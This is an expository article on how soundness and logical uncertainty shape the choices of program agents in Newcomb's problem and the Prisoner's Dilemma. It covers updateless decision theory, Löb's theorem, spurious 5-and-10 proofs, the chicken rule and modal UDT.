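# Soundness and logical uncertainty in agents that reason about their own and others' decisions

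## What does it mean for an agent's reasoning to be sound, and why do its decisions depend on it?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions. Most decision theorists assume that the agent can work out what each action would lead to, and ask how it should weigh the results. A smaller branch, which developed in online discussions from about 2009 and later in papers by logicians and computer scientists, treats working out the results as the hard part. The agent in this work is a computer program that can read its own source code and often that of other agents. To find out what an action would lead to, it has to establish mathematical facts about programs, including facts about what it is about to do.

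An agent's reasoning engine may search for formal proofs or assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A proof-searching engine is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound engine can still miss truths that its axioms do not settle or that it runs out of time to prove. Whether the engine is sound affects what the agent chooses and whether it can predict itself or cooperate with others.

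### Two problems in which an agent must reason about itself

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that bears his name, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other is closed, and holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, or nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The predictor is nearly always right and has already filled the boxes. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) sets out the payoffs as a matrix:

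| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Yet agents who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and those who take both with $1,000. Philosophers still disagree about which of these facts should decide the choice.

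If the agent is a program, a predictor that is nearly always right about it has most likely read its code or run a copy of it. The contents of the closed box therefore depend on the calculation that the agent is about to perform. To work out what is in the box, the agent has to reason about its own output.

The Prisoner's Dilemma raises the same difficulty with two agents. Each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Any payoffs in the same order make the same game. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player gains by switching alone.

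Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, consider a single round of this game between programs that can read each other's source code. They start from an older argument that two players in the same position who reason equally well will choose the same move. If so, the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each, so both should cooperate. With access to source code, a program can check its opponent's code instead of relying on the vague premise that the players are alike. Two programs that do this by simulating each other never finish, because each simulation contains another. A program can avoid this problem by searching for a proof about its opponent's behaviour, which does not require running the opponent.

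### The mathematical intuition module

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed a general design for agents in this position, later called updateless decision theory. The agent has source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and observations, and must pick an output Y. The world is a program, or a list of possible programs P1, P2 and so on, some of which call S as a subroutine. The agent's preferences are a utility function U over the ways those programs might run. To choose Y, the agent considers how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X.

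Some of the answer is easy to trace, since any program that calls S receives Y. But a program may instead call a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, and the agent's choice settles what that program does as well. A predictor's copy of the agent is a case of this kind. To find such links the agent needs mathematics, and it will not always find them, because it is not "logically omniscient": it does not know every consequence of what it knows. Dai therefore assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies beliefs. For each possible output Y it gives a probability distribution P_Y over the execution histories E of the world programs, and the agent returns the Y with the largest value of

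Σ P_Y(E) · U(E).

Dai called the use of expected utility here a temporary placeholder, to stand until someone works out how to handle mathematical uncertainty.

In one of Dai's examples, the agent's decision depends entirely on the probabilities that the module assigns. An agent holds $100 when someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent may hand over the $100. On tails, it receives $10,000 if a predictor concludes that it would have handed over the $100 on heads. Suppose that the module gives probability p to a favourable prediction if the agent's policy is to pay, and q if its policy is to refuse. Paying is then worth ½ · 0 + ½ · (100 + 10,000p), and refusing is worth ½ · 100 + ½ · (100 + 10,000q). Paying is worth more only if p exceeds q by more than one percentage point. The agent therefore keeps its $100 if the module assigns no link between its policy and the prediction, but pays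 if the module assigns even a weak link that exceeds this threshold.

Dai left the module unspecified. Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) uses a proof search for it. His world is a function, world(), that calls another function, agent(), and returns a payoff. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u", then takes the action with the largest u it found. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can find short proofs, without examining its own code, that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000, so it takes one box.

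The agent has proved that if it takes one box, the box contains a million, and it then takes one box. If its proof engine is sound, the implication is true, and since the agent has taken one box, the million is there. If the engine is unsound, the implication might be false and the box empty.

However, soundness guarantees a correct payoff prediction only for the action the agent takes. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so any claim about what an action implies is true if the agent doesn't take that action. A commenter on Slepnev's post used this to construct a module that misleads its agent with true statements. Suppose action 1 yields 1000 and action 2 yields 5. The module assigns 99% probability to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent compares 1 with 5, takes action 2 and receives 5. Both statements are then true, so the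 module would get nearly full marks on a test that scored it on truth alone.

The agent compares options even though all but one of them are mathematically impossible. Vladimir Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), described the agent as controlling programs that take no inputs, so their output is already settled. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected to this feature in a related theory. He saw no reason for an agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A, which is an ordinary possibility because such agents could exist. The objection is fair, but his alternative brings back the original difficulty of whether the predictor's copy would also have been different if the agent's code had been. This approach needs a way to determine which parts of the world vary with the agent, which the proof search in Slepnev's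 design does by inference.

The other way to fill Dai's slot is with a procedure that assigns probabilities to statements before any proof is available. Both ways require a clear understanding of what a proof system can and cannot do.

### Proof systems and their virtues

A proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference, simple enough that a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard system for the natural numbers. Its axioms govern addition, multiplication and the successor operation S, which takes each number to the next. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Since 1 is S(0), they give 1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2, so PA proves that 1 + 1 = 2.

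Logicians write PA ⊢ A for the claim that PA proves A. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it, and "some number encodes a PA proof of A" is then itself a statement of arithmetic, abbreviated □A. Levine explains in *Math for AI Safety* (2026) that PA ⊢ A is an assertion made from outside the system, while □A is a sentence that PA can use within its own proofs. In a simple case such as 1 + 1 = 2, PA proves the statement and, by checking the proof given above, also proves □(1 + 1 = 2).

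A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. PA with the added axiom 0 = 1 is inconsistent, because PA already proves that 0 and 1 differ. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves everything. Logicians write ⊥ for a contradiction, and □⊥ is the sentence "PA proves a contradiction".

A system is sound if all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. A system whose only axiom is "1 + 1 = 3", with no other axioms to define the symbols, is consistent but not sound, because the axiom is false. Most work on these agents assumes that PA is sound, and uses this assumption to move from a proof that agents cooperate to the conclusion that they do. For instance, FairBot is a program that cooperates exactly when it proves that its opponent cooperates with it. *Policy-Conditioned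 Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) first derives inside the formal system that two copies of FairBot will cooperate, then uses soundness to conclude that they do cooperate and collect the payoff.

A weaker property than soundness is often enough. A Sigma-1 sentence claims that some number passes a test which a machine could carry out, such as "this program halts after some number of steps". A system is Sigma-1 sound if every such sentence it proves is true. A system would fail this condition if it proved that a program that counts upwards forever will halt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls this property 1-consistency. It matters for agents because □A is a Sigma-1 sentence, so an engine that is not Sigma-1 sound can be wrong about what a proof search will find. Conversely, PA proves every true Sigma-1 sentence, since a program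 that halts leaves a finite record of its run, which can be turned into a proof in PA. The truths that PA can fail to prove are of the form "this program never halts", or more complicated.

A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves the statement or its negation. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is complete. Peano arithmetic (PA) is incomplete, and by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem so is any other consistent system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise. Adding axioms to PA does not make it complete as long as the result still meets these conditions. An agent's engine can also be incomplete because it stops searching early. For example, a search that stops after ten symbols will not find the proof that 1 + 1 = 2.

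### A consistent system that is unsound

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that contains elementary arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. PA therefore does not prove the true sentence ¬□⊥, which means "PA does not prove a contradiction".

The theorem yields the standard example of a consistent but unsound system, which is PA with the added axiom □⊥ ("PA is inconsistent"). PA is in fact consistent, so the axiom is false and the system is unsound. To see that the system is still consistent, suppose it proved a contradiction. Then □⊥ would lead to a contradiction in PA, so PA alone would prove ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA can prove this only if it is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the enlarged system must be too.

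For each particular number, the system proves that this number does not encode a PA proof of a contradiction. It also proves that some number does. The system can't derive a contradiction from these claims because a finite proof can't go through every number one by one. An agent using this system would accept any bet that a search for contradictions in PA will eventually succeed, but the search would go on forever. The system is therefore consistent but not Sigma-1 sound.

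A theory can also be unsound only about statements more complex than claims that a program halts. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA is not Sigma-1 sound" has a false axiom, yet it proves no false claim that a program halts. A theory can therefore have some of these properties without the others, as follows.

| System | Consistent | Sigma-1 sound | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presburger arithmetic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
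| PA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| PA plus "PA is not Sigma-1 sound" | yes | yes | no | no |
| PA plus "PA is inconsistent" | yes | no | no | no |
| PA plus 0 = 1 | no | no | no | yes |

### Löb's theorem

We would like an engine to be able to establish its own soundness. PA cannot express "all my theorems are true" in a single sentence, because no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. It can express the claim one statement at a time, using the sentence □A → A ("if PA proves A, then A") for each statement A. Which of these sentences does PA prove?

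Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is unprovable. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is provable is in fact provable. Löb showed that it is in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). The paper's more general result is now called Löb's theorem: if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. Löb credited this result to a suggestion by the anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

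So PA proves □A → A only when it proves A. For example, it proves □(1 + 1 = 2) → 1 + 1 = 2 because it proves 1 + 1 = 2. If PA cannot prove a statement, it also cannot prove that the statement is true if PA proves it.

The proof needs two ingredients. The diagonal lemma provides self-reference: for any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ C(⌜B⌝), where ⌜B⌝ is the number that encodes B. The lemma gives only this equivalence, and the common gloss that B "says of itself" that it has property C is best taken loosely. The other ingredient is a set of three facts about □, the derivability conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Provability Logic* traces to the same paper by Löb:

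- Necessitation: if PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. Given an actual proof, PA can check it.
- Distribution: PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Proofs of A → B and of A combine into a proof of B.
- Internal necessitation: PA ⊢ □A → □□A. PA can carry out the reasoning behind necessitation for itself.

Necessitation applies only to theorems. PA does not in general prove A → □A, since a statement may be true without having a proof.

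Suppose, then, that PA proves □A → A. Every line below is a theorem of PA.

1. B ↔ (□B → A), for some sentence B. This is the diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if x encodes a provable sentence, then A".
2. □(B → (□B → A)), by necessitation from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □B → □(□B → A), by distribution from line 2.
4. □B → (□□B → □A), by distribution again, applied to the right-hand side of line 3.
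5. □B → □□B, by internal necessitation.
6. □B → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □B → A, from line 6 and the supposition that □A → A.
8. B, because line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. □B, by necessitation from line 8.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the supposition only at line 7. The earlier lines show in PA that if B is provable, so is A, and the supposition then lets us infer A from its provability. Löb pointed out that the same argument produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If B is true, then A follows. That is exactly what B claims, so B is true, and therefore so is A, whatever A is. Ordinary language lets us infer any sentence A from "A is true", but PA can't in general prove that if A is provable, then A holds, so in PA the argument yields a theorem rather than a paradox.

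Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is ⊥. If PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, then PA proves ⊥. But □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. If PA proves □A → A, then PA with ¬A added proves ¬□A. PA can verify that if it does not prove A, then PA with ¬A added is consistent. So PA with ¬A added proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, this extended system is inconsistent, which means that PA proves A.

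By Löb's theorem, an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove the general rule "whatever I prove is true", even if its reasoning is in fact sound. But an agent can be built to take an action if it finds a proof that it will take that action. If A is the statement that it takes the action, PA proves □A → A, because if a proof of A exists, the agent will find it and act. Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists.

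### Stronger systems and the limits of proof

Someone who trusts PA may as well add its consistency as an axiom, which gives PA+1. This theory is sound if PA is, and it proves something that PA does not. It cannot prove its own consistency, so one can repeat the step. Barasz and colleagues define PA+(n+1) as PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent, written ¬□…□⊥ with n + 1 boxes. For example, PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes the axiom ¬□⊥, that is, when PA proves □⊥, so the consistency of PA+1 is written ¬□□⊥.

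The extra strength of PA+1 matters even against the simplest possible opponent, a program that defects against everyone. PA proves that this program defects, but it does not prove that PA has no proof of the program's cooperation. Such a proof would make PA inconsistent, so to rule it out PA would have to prove its own consistency. PA+1 has that consistency as an axiom and can therefore rule the proof out. An agent whose decision depends on what another agent fails to prove will often need this extra strength. The tower has no last level, and some statements remain undecided at every level.

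Even an agent with a very strong system has limited time to reason, which ordinary probability theory ignores. Its rules give equivalent statements the same probability and give every theorem probability 1, so an agent that obeyed them would be logically omniscient. It would have to assign probability 0 or 1 to the claim that a particular thousand-digit number is prime, because arithmetic settles the question. A real agent with only a minute to think needs a probability in between to express its logical uncertainty. Levine gives the example of an agent that faces an unfamiliar program and wants graded confidence about what the program will do before the agent has a proof. Logical inductors, which assign steadily improving probabilities to mathematical sentences, are one way to provide that confidence.

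Giving up omniscience also removes an obstacle to choice. An omniscient program would know its own output, so it would give probability 0 to every action it was not going to take. The probability of a payoff u given an action a is P(u and a) divided by P(a), which is undefined for those actions because P(a) is zero. One commenter on Slepnev's post wrote that "Decision making is all about lack of logical transparency", because an agent can compare its options only while it has not yet worked out which one it will take.

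## How can valid proofs lead an agent to the worse option, and what prevents it?

An agent with a sound engine can still pick the worse of two options. The commenter on Slepnev's 2010 design had to build a misleading module to cause this, but an agent that knows enough about its own search can pick the worse option without one.

### The 5-and-10 problem

The usual illustration is a simple decision in which a universe program U returns 5 if the agent A takes one action and 10 if it takes the other. The agent can read its own source code and U's. In the version in *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), the agent searches for PA proofs of statements of the form "A = a → U = u". Once it has proved one such statement for each action, it takes the action with the highest u.

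PA has short proofs of "A = 5 → U = 5" and "A = 10 → U = 10", and an agent that finds both will take the 10. But if PA also proves that the agent does not take the 10, then it proves "A = 10 → U = 0" as well, because a false antecedent implies anything. An agent that finds this spurious counterfactual before it finds "A = 10 → U = 10" compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.

PA proves, by Löb's theorem, that the agent turns down the 10, which seems odd because the 10 is plainly better. Each line below is a theorem of PA if the two lines marked with an asterisk hold.

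1. A = 5 → U = 5, from the source code of U.
2. (∗) The agent finds the proof of line 1 and records 5 for that action.
3. □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10), because the agent takes only one action.
4. □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0), because a false antecedent implies anything.
5. (∗) □(A = 5) → the agent finds the proof of "A = 10 → U = 0" and records 0 for that action.
6. □(A = 5) → A = 5, because the agent then prefers 5 to 0.
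7. A = 5, by Löb's theorem.

PA is sound, so the agent does take the 5. Every line of this argument is true. The agent's forecast for the action it takes is correct, and "A = 10 → U = 0" is true only because the agent does not take the 10.

The asterisks mark the steps from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find it". For line 5, PA must prove that if a proof of "A = 10 → U = 0" exists, the search reaches it before any proof that gives the same action another value. Line 2 needs a similar fact about the 5. These steps can't work for every agent, because swapping the two actions would then let PA prove A = 10 as well, making PA inconsistent. The derivation threatens only an agent that can predict its own search, so it fails if the search order is too messy for PA to prove these facts.

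### Valid proofs from a bad searcher

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs threaten agents of this kind, and others asked for a formal example. Slepnev (2012) gave one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory). His agent checks a proof it receives from outside instead of searching for one itself. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is the best available, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works the problem out by its own means.

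The universe again pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A function Q supplies the proof. Let X be the statement "if the agent, given Q's output, takes action 1, the payoff is 5, and if it does not, the payoff is at most 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it reaches a proof of X, and hands that over. (Slepnev needs Q because a proof cannot be long enough to contain a statement about an agent that receives that very proof. It can contain a statement about a short program that generates it.)

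Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof, the agent checks and accepts it, and the agent takes action 1 for a payoff of 5. This makes both halves of X true, the second because its antecedent is false. So if X is provable, X is true. The proof system can itself prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent therefore accepts a valid proof and takes the 5.

Slepnev points out that such a searcher can arise by accident, even though nobody would build one deliberately. If the branch of U that returns 10 includes a long, complicated computation, the natural proof that this branch is better has to trace the computation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof in favour of action 1 doesn't involve the computation and stays about as long as before. A searcher that first tries actions likely to have short proofs, which seems a harmless heuristic, may then reach the spurious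 proof first. If the long branch returns 0 instead of 10, the same heuristic may lead the agent to the right action for the wrong reason.

In the discussion below Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), a reader proposed filtering out silly implications by discarding "P → Q" whenever the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q outright. Slepnev answered that he could defeat any such test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. A guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the exact order in which the system lists its proofs, and there was no general way to reason about that order.

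Another reader suggested a small chance that the agent acts at random, so that no action is impossible. In Newcomb's problem, this helps only if the agent and the predictor's copy of it randomise together. If they randomise separately and the agent normally takes both boxes, on the rare occasion when it takes one, the copy has almost certainly taken both, so the closed box is empty and taking one box looks worthless. Slepnev thought it unrealistic to assume that separate copies share their random numbers. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a related problem in which an agent takes the best action only when cosmic rays have damaged its hardware. The agent correctly associates that action with being damaged and having to pay a large sum for a reset, but this association is no reason to avoid the action.

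### The chicken rule

In April 2011, Vladimir Nesov formulated the remedy that worked: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". An agent that follows this rule looks for proofs that it will not take a given action, and takes that action if it finds one. This is called the chicken rule because the agent is pictured as playing chicken with the universe.

Slepnev's post builds the rule into an agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers correctly whether any given program eventually stops. The agent uses the oracle only to learn whether a formal system S, such as PA, proves a given statement. (A program that searches for a proof of the statement stops exactly if there is one.) Slepnev disliked the length limit in his earlier agent, an arbitrary constant that nothing in the universe program determines. With the oracle there is no limit to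 set. The agent has three steps:

1. If S proves A ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a value u such that S proves A = a → U = u. If some action has no such value, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
3. Return the action with the highest value found in step 2.

The test case is Newcomb's problem. The universe program calls the agent, A, once to determine what goes in the closed box and again to make the choice. A returns 1 to take only that box and 2 to take both. Two lemmas show that A returns 1.

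The first lemma is that S proves "A = 1 → U = 1,000,000" and "A = 2 → U = 1,000" by the same short proofs the 2010 agent could find.

The second is that S proves no other value for either action. Suppose it also proved, say, "A = 1 → U = 42". Together with the first lemma, this gives A ≠ 1, since U cannot be both 42 and 1,000,000. Step 1 then applies, and the agent returns 1, the action that S proved it would not take. S has therefore proved something false, which cannot happen if S is sound. So the agent gets past step 1, finds exactly one value for each action, compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box.

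The argument uses soundness only at that last point. Slepnev first wrote that the agent's move would make S inconsistent, then changed the word to "unsound" after a commenter named Misha objected. The correction depends on the order of the checks in step 1. Suppose the agent checks action 2 before action 1, and S proves A ≠ 1. To contradict itself, S would also have to prove A = 1. S can verify that it has proved A ≠ 1, but it would also have to show that the agent did not stop earlier, at action 2, and so that S does not prove A ≠ 2. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, showing this would amount to S proving its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent S cannot do that. S could therefore prove a falsehood, and so be unsound, without being inconsistent.

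For the action that the agent checks first, the consistency of S is enough. No other check comes before it, so if S proves that the agent does not take that action, S also proves that it does. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012), which rewrites the agent as a formula of PA and gives the proofs in full, shows that an agent with two actions never uses the chicken rule if PA+1 is consistent. With three actions, the consistency of PA+2 is needed, because a proof that the agent does not take the third action would yield a proof of □□⊥. Each further action requires the next theory in the sequence to be consistent. Sigma-1 soundness is enough for any number of actions. The agent therefore needs less than full soundness, but more than the consistency of S once it has a second action to check. If S is not Sigma-1 sound, the agent may take an action because S has "proved"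 that it will not.

A program that always returned 1 would do just as well in Newcomb's problem, but Slepnev's agent is of interest because the same code handles many other universes. For instance, it cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma because PA can prove that the two outputs match. The general guarantee is only that the agent takes an action whenever S proves it optimal. S itself cannot prove the second lemma or which action the agent will take, although a stronger theory such as ordinary set theory can prove both. Because S cannot settle the choice, the agent can still compare its actions, even though it is part of a deterministic universe.

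The guarantee holds only for what Slepnev called "fair" problems, roughly those in which the agent affects the payoff only through its action. Any design can fail in a universe that rewards agents for having a particular source code. Slepnev also could not handle games between different agents or games with different payoffs for each side.

A reader proposed dropping step 1, so that the agent would skip any action a for which S proves "A ≠ a" and choose the best of the rest. Nesov replied that if S proves that such an agent takes a certain action, the agent takes it, even if its reasoning contains no ground for thinking the action good. He compared this to asking what one will do according to the laws of nature, instead of what one should do. The chicken rule guarantees that the agent considers every action.

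### Is there another way to search?

The chicken rule seems artificial, but Benson-Tilsen shows that within a certain class of agents, no more natural search gives the same protection. These agents have a halting oracle but no explicit chicken rule. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The universe's payoff depends only on the action, and PA can prove the true payoff of every action.

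Such an agent can record only an action's true payoff or the first payoff on its list for that action. If PA proves a wrong payoff for an action, then because it also proves the right one, it proves that the agent does not take that action. It therefore proves every payoff for the action, including the first on the list, which the agent records before moving on.

The agent's choice therefore depends on two numbers for each action, its true payoff and its first-tried payoff. One action dominates another if its true and first-tried payoffs both exceed the other's first-tried payoff. An action is "safe" if it dominates every action with a higher true payoff and no action with a lower true payoff dominates it. A tie-breaking rule settles equal values. Benson-Tilsen proves that there is always exactly one safe action and that the agent takes it.

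Take three actions with these numbers:

| Action | True payoff | First payoff tried |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 4 | 8 |
| a2 | 7 | 5 |
| a3 | 9 | 2 |

The best action, a3, pays 9 but is not safe, because a2 dominates it (7 and 5 both exceed 2). Action a1 is not safe either, because it would have to dominate a2, and its true payoff of 4 is less than 5. Only a2 is safe, since it dominates a3 and a1 does not dominate it. The agent therefore takes a2 and gets 7.

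The reasoning is again the 5-and-10 argument. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take a3. The agent then records 2 for a3 and a higher value, 5 or 7, for a2, so it does not take a3. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take a3. The same argument fails for a1. If PA proved that the agent does not take a1, the agent would record 8 for a1, the highest of the three values, and would take it, so PA would be unsound. PA therefore has no such proof, and the agent records a1's true value of 4. Putting the optimistic 8 at the head of a1's list has the same effect as a chicken rule for that action.

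If we raise the first payoff tried for a3 from 2 to 6, no action dominates a3 any longer, so the agent takes it and gets 9. But this is lucky, because if a1 were worth 8 instead of 4, it would dominate a3 and the agent would settle for 8. Whoever writes the search order does not know the payoffs in advance, so they want an order that works for any payoffs.

Only one way of starting the proof search prevents this, which is to check first, for every action, whether it leads to the best possible payoff. Suppose instead that some possible payoff y is higher than the lowest first-tried payoff. Another action might be worth exactly y, in which case it dominates the action with the lowest first-tried payoff, and the agent will never take that action, however much it is worth. To rule this out, the lowest first-tried payoff, and therefore all the others, must be at least as high as any possible payoff.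 This requirement is another form of the chicken rule. If PA ever proved that the agent would avoid some action, the agent would record that action as having the best possible payoff and take it or another such action, and PA would be unsound.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions, and Benson-Tilsen calls it only "some small evidence" that agents which know all the logical consequences of their beliefs must limit their knowledge of themselves. The fixed search order is one of the less important assumptions. An agent must play chicken against each of its actions in turn and then choose the highest provable payoff if it learns about the universe only through an oracle for these implications, halts whatever the oracle might answer, and gets the best outcome in every simple universe with no ceiling on payoffs. The assumption that PA can prove a payoff for every action matters more, because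 it usually fails when the universe contains another agent that is also searching for proofs.

### Modal UDT

If the number of possible outcomes is finite, the agent can rank them from best to worst. "The best outcome imaginable" is then the first item on the list, and the agent needs no separate chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein define proof-based UDT this way. The agent goes through the outcomes in order and, for each one, goes through its actions. It takes the first action that PA proves leads to the outcome under consideration. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes the first action by default.

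In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the agent's possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent first checks whether PA proves that cooperating leads to 3, then whether it proves that defecting does. PA proves neither, since the copy will do the same as the agent. The agent then checks whether cooperating leads to 2. PA proves this, so the agent cooperates. If PA could prove that the agent defects, it would also prove that cooperating leads to 3, and the first check would succeed.

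Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, explain why such proofs do no harm. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take action a. Then PA also proves that taking a implies the best outcome, so the agent chooses an action while still considering that outcome. It cannot choose a, because PA would then have proved a falsehood. It must choose another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome, and since PA is sound, that action does lead there. So either PA proves no spurious implications, or the agent gets the best outcome anyway.

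The explicit rule has gone, and there is a further gain. Writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev recast the halting-oracle agent in provability logic, which adds the box to ordinary propositional logic and leaves out the rest of arithmetic. (The post had been circulating since 2014.) This version is known as modal UDT. Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, shows the translation on a small example. A universe pays 10 for action a1 and 5 for a2. The agent takes a1 if PA proves that a1 leads to 10. Failing that, it takes a2. Write A for "the agent takes a1" and U for "the payoff is 10". Reading the two programs gives

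- U ↔ A
- A ↔ □(A → U)

and substituting the first into the second gives A ↔ □(A → A). PA proves A → A, so the right-hand side is true, and the agent takes a1.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that the agent takes a1, and with it the spurious claim that a2 leads to 10. The claim is harmless because the agent considered a1 first. Suppose the agent considers a2 first instead. It now takes a1 only if PA does not prove that a2 leads to 10, so A ↔ ¬□(¬A → U). As U is equivalent to A, the part in brackets reduces to A, which leaves

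A ↔ ¬□A.

This is Gödel's sentence. PA is consistent, so the sentence is true, but PA does not prove it. The agent still takes a1 and gets 10, but PA can no longer prove that it will. The agent takes a2 exactly if PA proves that it takes a1, even though it was not given an explicit chicken rule.

In both cases, the definition determined A even though A appears on both sides. A general theorem of provability logic guarantees this whenever A occurs only inside boxes on the right. A solution then exists, any two solutions are provably equivalent, and a program can compute one. An ordinary computer can therefore work out what modal UDT does in a given universe, even though running the agent itself as a program would require a halting oracle.

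A decision problem is extensional if PA proves that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. For every such problem, there is a sound extension of PA with which modal UDT gets the best outcome that any agent could get. This extension adds to PA an axiom that lists the true payoff of each action, and it is sound because the axiom is true. It proves that the best action leads to the best attainable outcome and, because it is sound, does not prove that any action leads to a better one.

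However, the extension depends on the problem, and no single one works for every problem. For any fixed version of modal UDT, there is a universe that rewards an agent for choosing differently from that version and penalizes it for choosing the same. The payoff depends only on the action, so a trivial program that always takes the right action gets the reward. That version of modal UDT never can, because it can't choose differently from itself.

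### What the agent supposes when it supposes an untaken action

Modal UDT and the chicken-rule agent share some drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen mentions two doubts about playing chicken: the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its source code would keep the rule. A third drawback concerns what the agent's conditional statements are about.

A model of PA is any structure in which PA's axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, but there are also non-standard models, which contain additional numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. PA proves exactly those statements that hold in all its models. When the agent proves that action a leads to u, it has shown that u results in every model in which it takes a. The chicken rule guarantees at least one such model for each action, so the agent cannot prove contradictory outcomes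 for the same action.

In a non-standard model, only step 1 can make the agent take an action that it does not take in reality. Any ordinary proof is also a proof in that model, so steps 2 and 3 would lead the agent to the same choice as before. But in the model, an extra number passes the test for encoding a proof that the agent does not take a, and so the agent takes a. The agent uses such models to evaluate every action it does not take. For the action it checks first, these are models in which PA seems to be inconsistent. For later actions, PA may seem consistent while proving its own inconsistency.

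Often this makes no difference, because the payoffs are the same in those worlds. It does matter in a variant of the 5-and-10 problem. Action 2 gives 5. Action 1 gives 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives 0. Because PA is sound, this exception never applies to an agent that takes action 1, so a program that takes action 1 without any reasoning gets 10.

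The chicken-rule agent gets 5. Let C be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not", and suppose that PA proves C. Then PA proves that action 1 leads to 0, because the action pays 0 when such a proof exists. In step 3 the agent would prefer the 5, so it can take action 1 only through step 1, which requires a proof that it does not take action 1. So if PA proves C, C is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves C. The agent concludes that action 1 leads to 0 and takes action 2. Modal UDT makes the same choice for nearly the same reason. A similar weakness appears in Troll Bridge, a problem in which the payoff depends on whether the agent's logic is sound.

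The problem is arguably unfair, since the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent and not just on what the agent does. Every agent fails on some problem, and the failure above is specific to agents that use PA. (Causing the same failure in a stronger system would require a variant of the problem adapted to it.) But other failures are easier to detect. Suppose a universe rewards action 1 only if PA is consistent, and action 2 otherwise. An agent that reasons in PA finds no proof about either action, and an observer can see that it has no basis for choosing. In the problem above, the agent can prove exactly one payoff for each action, so it appears to know what it is doing. Yet it assigns action 1 a payoff of 0, when by common sense the action would have yielded 10.

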